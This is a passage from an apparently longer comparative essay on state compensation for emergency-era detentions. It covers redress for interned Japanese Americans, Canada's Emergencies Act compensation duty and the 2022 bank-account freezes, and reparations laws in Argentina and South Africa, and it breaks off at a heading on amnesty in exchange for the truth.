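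Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii did the most to solve the problem. In November 1989 Congress made the payments an entitlement. The U.S. Code's *§ 4215. Restitution* preserves the wording, which appropriated the maximum amount under the Act, $500 million a year, for each fiscal year from October 1990. Congress could still have repealed the entitlement, but survivors no longer needed a new vote every year to be paid.

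The first nine recipients collected their checks in Washington on 9 October 1990. The oldest, the Reverend Mamoru Eto, was 107. Attorney General Dick Thornburgh knelt to present checks to people in wheelchairs, and the money came with a letter of apology from President George H. W. Bush. More than 20,000 people received payment that month and another 22,800 in October 1991. Hayenhjelm's complaint that governments pay at a standard rate from other people's money applies here too, but the finding, the letter and the ceremony made it hard to see the payment as only a financial settlement.

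There were more survivors than Congress had expected. At $20,000 each, the original $1.25 billion would have paid 62,500 people, so in 1992 Congress raised the limit to $1.65 billion and extended eligibility. By the time the programme closed in February 1999, it had paid 82,219 people a little over $1.6 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Ten Year Program to Compensate Japanese Americans Interned During World War II* (1999). The department said it had accounted for almost 99 per cent of possible claimants. Community groups helped it find claimants, and officials sometimes accepted witnesses' sworn statements when there were no written records.

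### Eighteen dollars a day

The $20,000 payment comes to about $18 a day for someone who spent three years in a camp, or about $22 a day for two and a half years, the commission's example. Prices had risen roughly eightfold since 1942, so the payment was worth around $2,500 in 1942 dollars, or a little over $2 a day for three years. Roshaine Clarke's award in Jamaica, for a detention that lasted months, was more than five times the $20,000 payment.

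The tariff was also the same for everyone. Someone born in a camp shortly before it closed received as much as a farmer who had lost his land and spent three years in one. A daily rate, which some lawyers now propose for future detainees, would have distinguished between the two, but officials would have had to establish dates of entry and release for every claimant. Congress chose a sum that was easy to administer and in effect treated everyone as having suffered the same basic wrong. This is defensible as a symbolic apology, but much less so as compensation for a loss.

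### Who received nothing

Densho counts 71,946 recipients of redress payments who had been in the main camps, or about 60 per cent of the 120,000 people removed. Most of the rest had presumably died before August 1988, and their families got nothing. People who had been adults in 1942 were more likely to have died than those who had been children. The adults had also owned the farms and shops, so the payments largely failed to reach the people with the biggest financial losses.

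The Act also required claimants to have been citizens or permanent residents during the war. This excluded most of the roughly 2,300 Latin Americans of Japanese descent whom the United States had brought to its camps by agreement with several governments, mainly Peru's. NCRR says the government wanted them as hostages to exchange for prisoners. American officials then classified them as illegal aliens, although the United States itself had brought them there. Some later gained permanent residence backdated to their arrival, and 189 of them received the full $20,000.

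The others sued in 1996, in a case called Mochizuki, and the government settled by agreeing to apologize and pay each of them $5,000, as long as money remained in the fund. The fund's limit of $1.65 billion was enough for 82,500 full payments, and the office had already made nearly that many. The office paid 145 of the Latin Americans before the money ran out, and hundreds more had to wait for Congress to provide extra funds in the summer of 1999. A few rejected the settlement. One of them, Art Shibayama, sued and lost. In 2020, two years after he died, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that the United States had violated his rights and recommended reparation, but it had no power to make the government pay.

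In 1992 Congress extended eligibility to about 40 surviving spouses and parents who were not of Japanese descent but had gone to the camps with their families. Lawsuits won payment for some 900 people in the same position as Linda Consolo, who was born in Utah after her parents fled the coast in March 1942 ahead of the removals. But the office refused those born after 20 January 1945, reasoning that their parents could have gone home by then.

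German and Italian immigrants whom the government had interned individually got nothing either. Arthur Jacobs, the American-born son of a German internee, argued that the Act discriminated against him. A federal appeals court rejected his argument in 1992, reasoning that Congress had good evidence of racial prejudice against Japanese Americans, while Germans had at least had individual hearings. But some of those hearings were poor, and an innocent German American may have been confined for just as long. A law that bases redress on the government's motive will exclude people who suffered similar harm for other reasons.

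### The case against paying

Many House Republicans opposed the bill because of its cost. Daniel Lungren, a California congressman and the commission's vice-chair, agreed that the detentions were a grave injustice but dissented from the recommendation to pay individuals. He thought it wrong to make taxpayers in the 1980s pay for decisions made forty years earlier, and he asked whether the government would next have to pay for slavery and its treatment of Native Americans. S. I. Hayakawa, a former senator of Japanese descent who had spent the war in Chicago, found the demand for money embarrassing.

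The argument about taxpayers would also rule out paying pensions and debts that earlier legislators took on, which governments do constantly. The worry about precedent had more force. Congress partly met it by paying only people who had themselves suffered, so the Act set no direct precedent for paying descendants of slaves. But this limit also rewarded delay, because the longer Congress waited, the fewer people it would have to pay.

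Other opponents denied there was any wrong to redress. McCloy insisted to the end that the removals had been a reasonable precaution. David Lowman, a former intelligence official, pointed to decoded Japanese diplomatic messages from 1941 about recruiting spies on the West Coast. The commission considered the messages in an addendum and did not change its conclusion. Even if some of the recruiting had succeeded, that would have been a reason to look for the recruits, not to imprison children and grandparents. McCloy himself had decided by the spring of 1943 that the exclusion was no longer necessary, so his argument cannot justify the last year and a half of it.

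In the Senate, Jesse Helms proposed withholding payment until Japan compensated the families of those killed at Pearl Harbor. His proposal repeated the mistake of 1942 by treating Americans of Japanese descent as answerable for Japan. The Senate rejected the proposal overwhelmingly.

### What the Act prevents

Congress listed discouraging similar injustices among the Act's purposes, but it relied almost entirely on education to achieve this. A nine-member board was to sponsor research and teaching about the camps. Supporters had hoped for $50 million, but the board eventually received $5 million. The Act puts no new limit on what a president can order and gives future detainees no rights.

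The payments are also unlikely to deter officials, because nobody who took part in the decision to incarcerate Japanese Americans paid any of the money. Roosevelt and DeWitt had been dead for decades when the payments began.

An older statute, the Non-Detention Act, does more. Congress passed it in 1971 with the camps in mind, and it forbids the government to detain a citizen except under an act of Congress. This would make it harder for a president to act alone, but in 1942 Congress supported the removals and made it a crime to disobey the military's orders. A frightened Congress could support such removals again. The act also does not protect non-citizens.

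The Supreme Court repudiated Korematsu in 2018, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, a case about President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the 1944 decision was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and had been overruled "in the court of history", a phrase the commission had used 35 years earlier. But the Court upheld the travel restrictions. Roberts rejected the comparison with Korematsu because he thought removing citizens explicitly on grounds of race was nothing like a neutrally worded rule about which foreigners may enter. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the majority was repeating Korematsu's basic error of accepting a claim of national security without looking hard at the evidence. Roberts clearly ruled out new race-based camps for citizens, but he did not settle how much judges should trust the government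 in less extreme cases, which are more likely to arise.

### The Alien Enemies Act in 2025 and 2026

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which the government used in the Second World War to intern Japanese, German and Italian nationals, is still in force. It allows a president to detain and remove nationals of a hostile country during a declared war, or when that country's government carries out or threatens an invasion or "predatory incursion". Executive Order 9066, by contrast, covered citizens as well. Before 2025, presidents had used the Act only in declared wars, according to WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*.

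On 14 March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act against Venezuelans whom his administration considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. The next day the government flew people to a prison in El Salvador, although a federal judge had ordered it to stop. More than 250 of the migrants it sent there returned to Venezuela that July under a deal.

Both sides could cite court decisions from the 1940s. Government lawyers cited *Ludecke v. Watkins*, a 1948 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to second-guess the president on whether the war with Germany had ended. The Court relied on the same decision in April 2025 when it ruled that detainees must get notice and a real chance to challenge their removal. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, objecting that the Court had acted hastily and sent the cases to other courts. She remarked that in *Korematsu* the Court had at least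 left a record of how it went wrong.

The law professor Stephen Vladeck concludes from the public evidence that the government has removed nobody under the Act since those first flights, and he largely credits the Court's insistence on notice. The Court stepped in within weeks in 2025, whereas Fred Korematsu waited two and a half years for it to decide his case, which he lost.

But it never ruled on whether the proclamation was lawful. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in September 2025 that there was no invasion or predatory incursion, but the full court set this ruling aside. On 13 August 2026, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) dismissed the appeal in *W.M.M. v. Trump* because the government had by then used ordinary immigration law to remove all three men who brought it. Judge James Ho would have upheld the proclamation because, in his view, judges should defer when a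 president declares an invasion. Ho's deference is much like the Court's in 1944, except that the men in this case were not citizens and a statute gave the president some power over them.

Other judges have cited the camps as a warning about ordinary immigration detention. On 10 September 2026 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the administration's policy of holding immigrants without a chance of release on bond. Judge Nicole Berner compared the policy to the wartime detentions and called it even more expansive, according to ABC News' *Appeals court cites detention of Japanese Americans in ruling* (2026). *A Case Against Mass Deportation* (Bloch, 2026) also uses Korematsu as a negative precedent. In November the actor George Takei, whom the government detained as a child, led a re-enactment of the case in Los Angeles. *George Takei leads reenactment of landmark Supreme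 Court case* (Tanglao, 2026) linked it to current immigration raids. The education fund was meant to encourage this kind of public memory, which may influence judges more than the payments do.

The Civil Liberties Act covers only wartime acts against people of Japanese ancestry, so it does not give the people whom the government sent to El Salvador a claim to compensation. No appeals court ruling that the 2025 proclamation was unlawful remains in force. To get comparable redress, those sent to El Salvador would have to persuade Congress to pass a new law.

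## Canada: a duty to compensate written into emergency law

The people whom the United States sent to El Salvador would need a new law to get redress, but Canada already has one for people harmed by federal emergency measures. Since 1988, the Emergencies Act has required a minister to pay reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers loss, injury or damage because of such a measure, even if the measure was lawful and nobody was at fault. A commitment like this, made in advance, would have helped Ashmeed Mohammed in Trinidad. The Canadian government has declared an emergency under the Act only once, during a protest by truckers and others in 2022, and there is little sign that the promise of compensation had any effect.

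### The War Measures Act

The Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act, which Parliament passed in August 1914. Under the old law, cabinet could proclaim that a war, invasion or insurrection existed or threatened. The proclamation was conclusive proof of the emergency, so nobody could argue in court that there wasn't one (Niemczak and Rosen, Library of Parliament, 2001). Cabinet could then make whatever orders it thought necessary. Its powers included censorship, arrest, deportation and the seizure of property, according to the legal magazine LawNow. During the First World War the government interned thousands of people of Ukrainian descent and put them to work on labour projects.

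In 1942 the government used the Act to remove about 22,000 Japanese Canadians, most of them citizens, from the coast of British Columbia. It then sold their houses, farms and fishing boats without their consent. After the war it sent almost 4,000 people to Japan, many of them born in Canada. It kept the rest away from the coast until April 1949, more than four years after the United States ended its own exclusion. The Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, upheld the deportation orders, even for citizens. LawNow quotes Lord Wright's opinion that Parliament needed considerable freedom to judge the country's interests.

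The last use of the Act was in peacetime. In October 1970 the FLQ, a violent separatist group in Quebec, kidnapped James Cross, a British diplomat, and Pierre Laporte, a Quebec minister whom its members later killed. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau invoked the Act at the request of Quebec's premier. Police arrested nearly 500 people, including students and union members, and released most of them without charge.

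The October Crisis is a harder case than the removals of 1942. The FLQ was a real danger, and police had to act before they knew who belonged to it, so some of the arrests may have been justified wrongs. But the Act gave the people arrested no claim to compensation, because its only compensation clause covered property the government had appropriated.

### Two changes in 1988

By the 1980s the War Measures Act had few defenders. According to Niemczak and Rosen, the main complaints were that it gave the government too much power, Parliament too little control and the courts no role, and that its compensation scheme was inadequate. The National Association of Japanese Canadians campaigned for both redress and reform of the Act. It achieved both in 1988, when the Emergencies Act became law on 21 July and, on 22 September, Prime Minister Brian Mulroney apologised to Japanese Canadians in the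 House of Commons and announced a settlement.

The settlement gave each surviving victim 21,000 Canadian dollars, then worth about 17,000 US dollars. This was less than the $20,000 that the US Congress had promised Japanese Americans a few weeks earlier. The government also offered to clear people convicted under the wartime orders and to restore citizenship to those it had sent to Japan, and it paid for community projects and a race relations foundation. Like the American law, the settlement made no individual payments to the families of people who had already died. It was a one-off agreement with one community and did not cover people harmed in future emergencies.

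Parliament wrote the Emergencies Act with those people in mind. In direct response to 1942, one clause bars cabinet from using the Act to detain citizens or permanent residents because of their race, religion or national or ethnic origin. The Act also separates threats to public order from wars, natural disasters and international crises. A government that faces a group like the FLQ can now declare a public order emergency, which lasts 30 days unless renewed and gives it much narrower powers than a war emergency would. In every category, cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that the emergency exists, and judges can examine those grounds.

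### How the compensation duty works

Suppose, during an emergency, the government orders banks to freeze the accounts of people who fund a violent group. A bank freezes the account of a nurse with the same name as one of them. She cannot pay the rent on a flat she was about to move into, so she loses the flat and a $2,000 deposit. Part V of Canada's *Emergencies Act* sets out her rights.

She cannot sue the official who gave her name to the bank if he acted in good faith. Section 47 protects ministers, public servants and people who provide services under an emergency order from claims for damages. But it does not protect the Crown, as Canadian law calls the state, so she can still sue the government under ordinary law. To win, she would usually have to show that somebody broke a legal duty to her.

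Section 48 is easier to use because the minister "shall award reasonable compensation" for any loss, injury or damage that results from an act under the emergency law. The nurse has to show that the freeze caused her to lose money, but not that anyone was careless or that the emergency was unnecessary. The duty therefore covers justified wrongs, which the UN texts do not cover.

Section 48 also covers anything "purported to be done" under the Act. Without these words, if a court ruled the declaration of emergency invalid, the government could argue that the freeze was never done under the Act and that it therefore owed no compensation under section 48.

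Section 48 has some gaps, though. It mentions only things officials do, while section 47 also mentions things they fail to do. If the government evacuated a town and then neglected the evacuees, as American officials neglected the Aleuts, it could argue that omissions caused some of the harm and that the victims would have to sue. Section 48 also does not cover losses from the emergency itself, such as a shop's lost sales during a riot. But it does not exclude people who helped to cause the emergency, although Nick thinks such people have no claim to reparations.

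To get her money, the nurse must sign a release giving up the right to sue the Crown over anything done under the Act. That is a lot to give up for $2,000, because the release covers more than the loss of her deposit. It does at least require her signature, unlike the American release or a deemed release that judges struck down in South Korea.

Once the Crown has paid her, it takes over her right to claim the same loss from anyone else responsible. If the official had given the bank her name out of spite, section 47 would not protect him, and the government could sue him for the $2,000. She would not have to wait for the government to recover the money from him. An official who acted in good faith would still pay nothing.

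Section 49 is the weakest part of the scheme. It lets cabinet make regulations on who is eligible, how and when they apply, how the minister should measure their losses and how much each person can receive. Cabinet can also pay some groups first or pay everyone only a share of what they lost. It can make these rules after the emergency, when it knows how many people it has harmed and how much it will cost to compensate them.

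Sections 50 to 52 limit this power. Cabinet must appoint a Federal Court judge as Assessor to hear appeals, which claimants must normally bring within three months of the minister's decision. Suppose cabinet has set a maximum of $500 for frozen accounts. The minister can pay the nurse only that much, but the judge can ignore the maximum and award her the full $2,000, which the minister must then pay. The judge's decision is final, apart from judicial review of its legality.

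Section 56 requires the government to pay compensation out of its general revenue. Parliament does not have to vote the money separately, so claimants should not face the delay that Japanese Americans suffered.

Section 63 of the current Act also requires cabinet to set up an inquiry within 60 days of the end of an emergency, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days. But the Act does not require anyone to apologise to the nurse, or to tell her bank and landlord that she had done nothing wrong.

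### Frozen accounts in 2022

For about three weeks in January and February 2022, protesters filled the centre of Ottawa, many of them in large trucks that blocked the streets around Parliament. Many opposed COVID-19 restrictions, while others had other grievances with the government. Trucks also blocked major border crossings to the United States. On 14 February Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, Pierre Trudeau's son, declared a public order emergency, the first declaration under the Act (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026).

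Cabinet issued two sets of rules the next day. The Minister of Justice's *Emergency Measures Regulations* (2022) banned assemblies that were likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting trade or traffic, interfering with critical infrastructure or supporting serious violence. They also banned most travel to such assemblies and any material support for them. The government could order towing companies to remove vehicles, but had to pay them the market price. People who suffered any other loss because of the regulations could apply for compensation under Part V.

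The Minister of Justice's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) required banks, insurers, crowdfunding sites and other financial firms to stop dealing with any "designated person". It defined the term as anyone who took part, even indirectly, in a banned activity. The order included no list of names, so each firm had to work out which of its customers were covered. Police helped by giving financial institutions details of 18 people, 39 vehicles and 170 Bitcoin addresses, according to the government's written answers in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #57 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*.

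According to the same answers, firms froze about 280 accounts, credit cards and credit lines, with a total value of about $7.9 million. Nearly half of the money, $3.8 million, came from a payment processor. If that was a single account, the average for the rest was under $15,000. Another official estimate, on openparliament.ca (2022), was about 260 accounts and $7.8 million. The emergency ended on 23 February, and the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, said that firms had unfrozen all the accounts by the following day.

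It is unclear how many of these freezes were mistakes. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Angelina Mason, a lawyer for the Canadian Bankers Association, told a parliamentary committee that the association knew of none. But when a member asked how customers could dispute a freeze, she said only that they would contact their bank, or the police if the bank had acted on police information. Because customers had no formal way to report a mistake, the association's statement is weak evidence that there were none.

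The order also protected firms from civil claims for complying with it, so a customer whose bank froze the wrong account would probably have had to seek compensation from the Crown. Unlike the regulations, the order did not mention Part V, so these customers would have had to find out for themselves that they could claim under section 48, which applies to any order under the Act.

### An inquiry and two courts

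Cabinet appointed Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, to lead the inquiry. An order about the new commission in the Canada Gazette is dated Monday, 25 April 2022, one day after the sixtieth day since the emergency ended, which was a Sunday. Rouleau's report reached Parliament on 17 February 2023, a day before the deadline. He concluded that the government had met the Act's very high standard for declaring an emergency, though he accepted that reasonable people could disagree.

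In January 2024, Federal Court judge Richard Mosley ruled that there had been no national emergency and that the decision to declare one was unreasonable. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld that ruling on 16 January 2026. *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers* (Jain, 2026) sets out their reasons.

The Act requires a threat to national security. The government relied on the part of the definition that covers serious violence against people or property in support of a political aim. It argued that making critical infrastructure unusable was violence against property. The judges replied that violence means bodily harm to people or physical damage to property, so economic disruption was not enough. The Act also requires that neither the provinces nor other federal laws can deal with the situation. But police had already dealt with the blockade at Coutts, in Alberta,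 under ordinary law. The judges thought that the authorities had too few police and that new powers did not solve this problem.

The measures also violated Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The ban on assemblies applied even to peaceful protesters, which breached freedom of expression. The economic order required banks to give the police and the intelligence service customers' financial information without a warrant, which breached the protection against unreasonable searches. The court noted that banks had used the news to decide whose accounts to freeze, and that innocent people had no procedure for challenging a freeze. Such a procedure would have been an inexpensive form of redress and could have worked within days.

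The government says the judges were second-guessing cabinet with hindsight, according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Ministers did have to decide in days what judges later considered for years, but the legal test concerns what cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe at the time, and the appeal court thought events at Coutts had already shown that ordinary law could work. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals on issues raised by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Canadian Constitution Foundation.

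More than four years after the emergency, it is still not settled whether the freezes were unnecessary acts, justified wrongs or neither. Compensation under section 48 does not depend on the answer, so the government could have started paying people in March 2022.

### What happened to compensation

In a written question of 5 April 2022, published on openparliament.ca (2022), a Member of Parliament asked whether the government had set up a fund for people whose accounts had been frozen through error or mistaken identity. Another question that month asked for details of all payments to towing companies and other suppliers, and of every claim under Part V. In the Senate, Don Plett asked about frozen accounts on 26 April 2022. The government tabled its reply on 20 March 2024, according to the Senate of Canada's *Frozen Bank Accounts* (2024).

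There is no known record of a payment under section 48, and no obvious trace of a minister designated to award compensation or of regulations explaining how to apply. The government could still have settled a few small claims without attracting attention, but someone who wanted to claim in the spring of 2022 would have struggled to find out whom to write to. Under the emergency regulations, people had to apply in accordance with Part V and "any regulations made under that Part, as the case may be", which suggests that the drafters were not sure any would be made.

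Perhaps few people tried. The freezes lasted nine days at most, and many losses must have been small, such as a fee for a missed payment. Some account holders had taken part in the protest and may not have wanted to settle with a government they despised. The release was another reason to hold back, because anyone who signed one in 2022 to recover a bank fee would have given up the right to sue over Charter breaches that the courts later confirmed.

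Cost is a much less likely explanation. Even paying $100 a day for every frozen account, card and credit line, whether or not the freeze was a mistake, would have cost the government about $250,000 over nine days.

### Which parts were concrete and binding

The inquiry was the most concrete part of the promise, at least as to timing. Cabinet met both of the Act's deadlines with almost no time to spare, which suggests that the deadlines made a difference. They were public, so the opposition and the press would have noticed a delay at once. The Act was less specific about how the inquiry should work. Cabinet chose the commissioner who would judge its own decision, wrote his terms of reference, and was free to ignore his recommendations. Rouleau held public hearings and questioned the prime minister, but a less independent commissioner could have done much less and still satisfied the Act.

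The duty to compensate is only partly specific. It establishes who pays and covers anyone who suffers a loss. But "reasonable compensation" could mean almost any amount, and the Act sets no date for designating a minister, accepting applications or deciding a claim. The American law of 1988, by contrast, set a fixed sum.

On paper, the duty to compensate is also binding. The minister has no discretion to refuse a valid claim, a judge can override the maximum, and the money is available. But a claimant can appeal only against a minister's decision, so if cabinet never designates a minister, there is nothing to appeal. The claimant could ask the Federal Court to order the government to do its duty, and might well win, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover a $50 bank fee. The right is therefore most useful to people with large losses, and in 2022 most losses were probably small. Parliament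 could also repeal Part V, as it could any ordinary statute.

The limits on declaring an emergency have proved the most binding part of the Act. Civil liberties groups have twice won rulings enforcing them, despite the government's opposition throughout the case. But a ruling that cabinet acted unlawfully does not itself compensate anyone. If the Supreme Court upholds the ruling, people whose accounts were frozen will have a stronger case for damages. If it sides with the government on both the declaration and the Charter, section 48 will be the only realistic route to compensation for most of them.

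## Argentina and South Africa: truth commissions after states of siege and emergency

Canada's dispute concerns a nine-day freeze on bank accounts, and the government could say roughly how many accounts were frozen. In Argentina and South Africa the emergencies lasted for years. Police and soldiers also secretly tortured and murdered people, which no emergency law allowed, and they denied most of it. Both states had to find out what had happened to whom before they could apologise or pay compensation, and each gave that job to a truth commission.

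Argentina's commission passed its evidence to the courts and could not offer immunity, while South Africa's could protect a torturer from prosecution and lawsuits if he told the whole truth about what he had done. Argentina's victims later received much more compensation than South Africa's, although Argentina's current government has made them wait a long time for payment.

### How a truth commission works

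A president or parliament decides which abuses and years a truth commission should investigate and when it must report. President Raúl Alfonsín created Argentina's National Commission on the Disappearance of Persons in December 1983, days after the military government ended, to find out what had happened to people who had vanished. Its remit mostly excluded people whom the government had openly imprisoned.

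South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Parliament created in 1995 and Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired, had a wider mandate. It covered killing, abduction, torture and severe ill-treatment from 1960 to 1994. But people the police had held for a few weeks under emergency rules counted as victims only if the commission judged their treatment severe enough. The millions of people whom apartheid laws had forced off their land did not count as victims on that ground.

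Truth commissions mainly take statements from survivors and relatives, which staff compare with other statements and with prison, hospital and cemetery records. Argentine commissioners also took survivors to police stations and barracks, where people who had been blindfolded for months recognised a staircase or a tiled floor. The South African commission took more than 21,000 statements, and about a tenth of the victims testified in public, often on television.

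South Africa's truth commission had more power to compel evidence than Argentina's. It could summon witnesses and seize papers. Argentina's commission could demand documents from officials but could not compel anyone to testify, and the armed forces gave it very little.

A truth commission ends by publishing findings and recommendations. It cannot convict anyone, and governments are usually free to ignore its recommendations. The Argentine report, *Nunca Más* ("Never Again"), appeared in September 1984. It listed 8,960 people who were still missing and about 340 secret detention centres, and warned that the list was incomplete. The number of missing people is a minimum, because it includes only cases that somebody dared to report and that staff could document within nine months. Human rights groups generally speak of 30,000 disappeared. President Javier Milei has said that somebody made up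 this larger number at a desk to collect subsidies, according to a report on the website of Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo, the grandmothers who search for children stolen under the dictatorship.

### The state of siege and the disappeared

Argentina's state of siege ran from 6 November 1974 to 28 October 1983, according to the legal scholar Vocos Conesa. It began under an elected government, sixteen months before the coup of March 1976. During a state of siege, the constitution let the president hold people without charge unless they chose to leave the country. The generals soon suspended that choice. Lawyers described such prisoners as being "at the disposal of the executive". More than 8,000 people were held this way, some for over seven years.

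Unlike the disappeared, these prisoners were named in a decree, and their families usually knew where they were. According to Abuelas, armed men kidnapped the disappeared on suspicion of dissent, took them to secret centres and tortured them. They killed most of them, throwing some alive from aircraft into the River Plate. They also took around 500 children, including babies born in captivity, and gave many of them to military families.

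### Trials, amnesties and trials again

In 1985 a civilian court tried nine members of the juntas. The prosecution built its case on the commission's files. The court considered about 700 individual cases and heard more than 800 witnesses. It convicted five defendants, including General Jorge Videla, and acquitted four.

The court also ordered investigations of lower-ranking officers. Many officers resisted, some by mutiny, and Congress gave in. The Full Stop law of 1986 set a short deadline for new cases, and the Due Obedience law of 1987 excused most of the remaining suspects on the grounds that they had followed orders. President Carlos Menem then pardoned the convicted commanders.

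Neither amnesty law covered the theft of children, which gave lawyers a way to challenge both. In 2000 Abuelas and CELS, a human rights law group, brought a case in which prosecutors could charge people with stealing a baby girl but could not charge anyone with her parents' disappearance. A judge struck down the two laws in 2001, Congress annulled them in 2003, and the Supreme Court upheld the annulment in 2005. By September 2025 the reopened trials had produced 1,202 convictions and 213 acquittals. An amnesty that Congress passes under pressure may not last, but this one protected people for about sixteen years, and many victims and suspects died in that time.

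### A day's pay for each day in custody

Some former detainees sued the state for compensation in the 1980s, but the courts ruled that they had sued too late. They then went to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, and in a settlement there the government issued a decree in January 1991 to pay them, according to an Inter-American Court judgment in the database of CEJIL, a legal advocacy centre. That November, Congress offered much the same compensation to everyone who had been in their position.

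The resulting law, the Congreso de la Nación Argentina's *Ley 24.043* (1991), covers anyone the executive held on its own order during the state of siege, and civilians whom military courts detained. The ministry has to check only that the detention took place and how long it lasted. It does not have to ask whether the order was lawful, the prisoner was dangerous or the emergency was real. Ashmeed Mohammed lost in Trinidad on questions like these.

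Congress adopted this rule mostly to compensate people for the acts of a dictatorship, not because it thought that the state should pay for justified wrongs. But the law also covers detentions under the elected government of 1974 to 1976, when guerrilla groups were killing people, so it has probably compensated some prisoners whose detention a court would have upheld as necessary.

The formula is simple:

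compensation = days in custody × (monthly pay of the top civil-service grade ÷ 30)

In the 1990s that pay was about 2,240 pesos a month, and a peso was worth one US dollar. Compensation for each day in custody was therefore about $75, some four times the daily American figure for someone who spent three years in a camp. A woman held for 1,000 days would have received about $74,700. If she had died in custody on the last day, her heirs would have received that amount plus about $136,000, the equivalent of five more years in custody. If she had survived with very grave injuries, the extra sum would have been 30 per cent smaller, about $95,000.

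Compensation is based on the salary in force when the ministry grants the claim. This matters because inflation in Argentina would by now have made a sum fixed in pesos in 1991 almost worthless. The rule also means the state does not save money by delaying its decision, whereas the American payment of $20,000 lost value every year.

Under the law, someone whose claim the ministry refuses has ten days to appeal, and the court must rule within 20 days of receiving the file. A successful claimant receives six half-yearly instalments, the first within 60 days. If an instalment does not arrive, she can enforce it like a court judgment. In return, she gives up any other claim to damages for the detention. The law also let the state pay in long-term government bonds, which it often did, so people who needed cash had to sell their bonds for less than face value.

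The law counts house arrest and supervised release as detention, but for years officials refused to pay people who had to report regularly to the authorities, without a formal order, after leaving a secret prison. In 2020 the Inter-American Court ruled for one of them, Rufino Almeida. The Secretaría de Derechos Humanos de la Nación (2023), the government's human rights office, then invited others it had turned down to ask for a review by September 2024.

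### Payment for the disappeared

Families of the disappeared had to wait for the Congreso de la Nación Argentina's *Ley 24.411* (1994). It pays 100 times the monthly salary of the top grade for each person who disappeared or whom the armed forces, security forces or paramilitaries killed. In the 1990s this came to about $224,000, as much as a prisoner would have received for 3,000 days. The state of siege lasted nearly 3,280 days, so someone imprisoned throughout was entitled to more than the family of someone who was killed. Daily payments without a maximum can easily produce this seemingly unfair result.

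The rules of proof are generous. A family can prove a disappearance by showing that somebody reported it to the truth commission or to the government's human rights office. If the ministry is in doubt, it must decide in the family's favour. Relatives do not have to say that the person is dead, which many refused to do. The judge who identifies the heirs may not declare a death or suggest a date for one. If a disappeared person turns up alive, the family keeps the money.

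Courts and later governments widened both schemes. The Supreme Court extended the daily payment to people who had fled into exile. A 2004 law covered children born in custody or held with their parents, and the Congreso de la Nación Argentina's *Ley 26.564* (2009) covered cases dating back to June 1955.

The main criticism of the Argentine payments is that they were meant to buy off the victims. Congress passed both laws while the amnesties and pardons were in force, and Menem presented them as part of national pacification. Schneider (2026), in *La configuración del universo de sujetos víctimas en las Leyes Reparatorias argentinas*, finds that victims had feared since the first pension law of 1986 that the state would offer money in place of justice. The issue split the human rights movement, and López (2012) traces the movement's arguments. One group of the mothers of the disappeared, led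 by Hebe de Bonafini, refused the money.

These critics were right about the 1990s. But the release that claimants accept covers only damages, so it did not stop anyone from demanding a prosecution. When the trials resumed, families who had taken the money could testify like anyone else, and Schneider agrees that by then they no longer had to choose between money and justice. Anyone who refused payment on principle in 1995 gave up a lot of money, and the trials would have resumed even if they had accepted it.

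### The audit of 2024

Milei's government has not repealed the laws, but in 2024 it ordered an audit of every claim and suspended payments until it was finished. It also dismissed sixteen people from the office that handles claims, according to CELS's *Memoria Cancelada* (2024). Officials told El Cronista that they would pay nobody until they had completely reliable information (*El Gobierno dejará de indemnizar a las víctimas del terrorismo de Estado*). They put the average pending claim at about 85 million pesos, very roughly $90,000 at the official exchange rate of the time.

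The government stopped paying everyone, including people with decades-old decrees that proved their detention, though it was reasonable to look for fraud in a scheme with such generous rules of proof. Figures that Abuelas took from the justice ministry's own register add up to about 2,000 claims decided under the six main headings in 2023, 153 in 2024 and 771 in the first ten months of 2025. By then about 18,400 claims were waiting and 21 people were working on them. At the 2025 rate they would need about twenty years, and most of the former prisoners are already old. The drop is too large to be explained by how the figures were presented, even though Abuelas and CELS oppose the government.

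The laws allowed this because they set a deadline for almost everything except the ministry's first decision. A claimant can appeal against a refusal and enforce a late instalment, but neither remedy helps while the ministry leaves the claim undecided. People with frozen accounts in Canada seem to have faced the same problem. An Argentine owed $90,000 has more reason than they had to take on the burden of a lawsuit to get a court to order a decision.

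### South Africa's indemnities

South Africa's white minority government declared an emergency in parts of the country in July 1985 and in all of it in June 1986, and renewed it every year until 1990. Police detained tens of thousands of people without charge, some of them children. In *Emergency Law*, Grogan (1989) examined how the government limited or removed the courts' power to review officials' actions.

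One of these devices was an indemnity, a rule that protects officials or the state from being sued or prosecuted. Parliament had used indemnities before. On 21 March 1960 police shot dead 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville, and the government declared an emergency nine days later. An act of 1961, which the South African Department of Justice still publishes, protected officials for anything they had done in good faith to restore order since the day of the shooting. After the Soweto uprising of 1976, the South African Government's *Indemnity Act 13 of 1977* (1977) barred civil and criminal cases against the state as well as its officials. In the 1980s the government wrote the protection into the emergency regulations. This too was an advance commitment, made to officials, because police knew they had the protection before they went into a township.

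The good-faith condition was hard for victims to use. A 1986 indemnity act for Lebowa, one of the territories that the government had set aside for black people, required courts to presume good faith unless someone disproved it. A 1988 judgment of what is now the Supreme Court of Appeal quotes the clause. The father of a boy whom the police had shot would have had to prove what the officer was thinking, probably with only other officers as witnesses. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, he could at least have sued the state.

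### Amnesty in exchange for the truth

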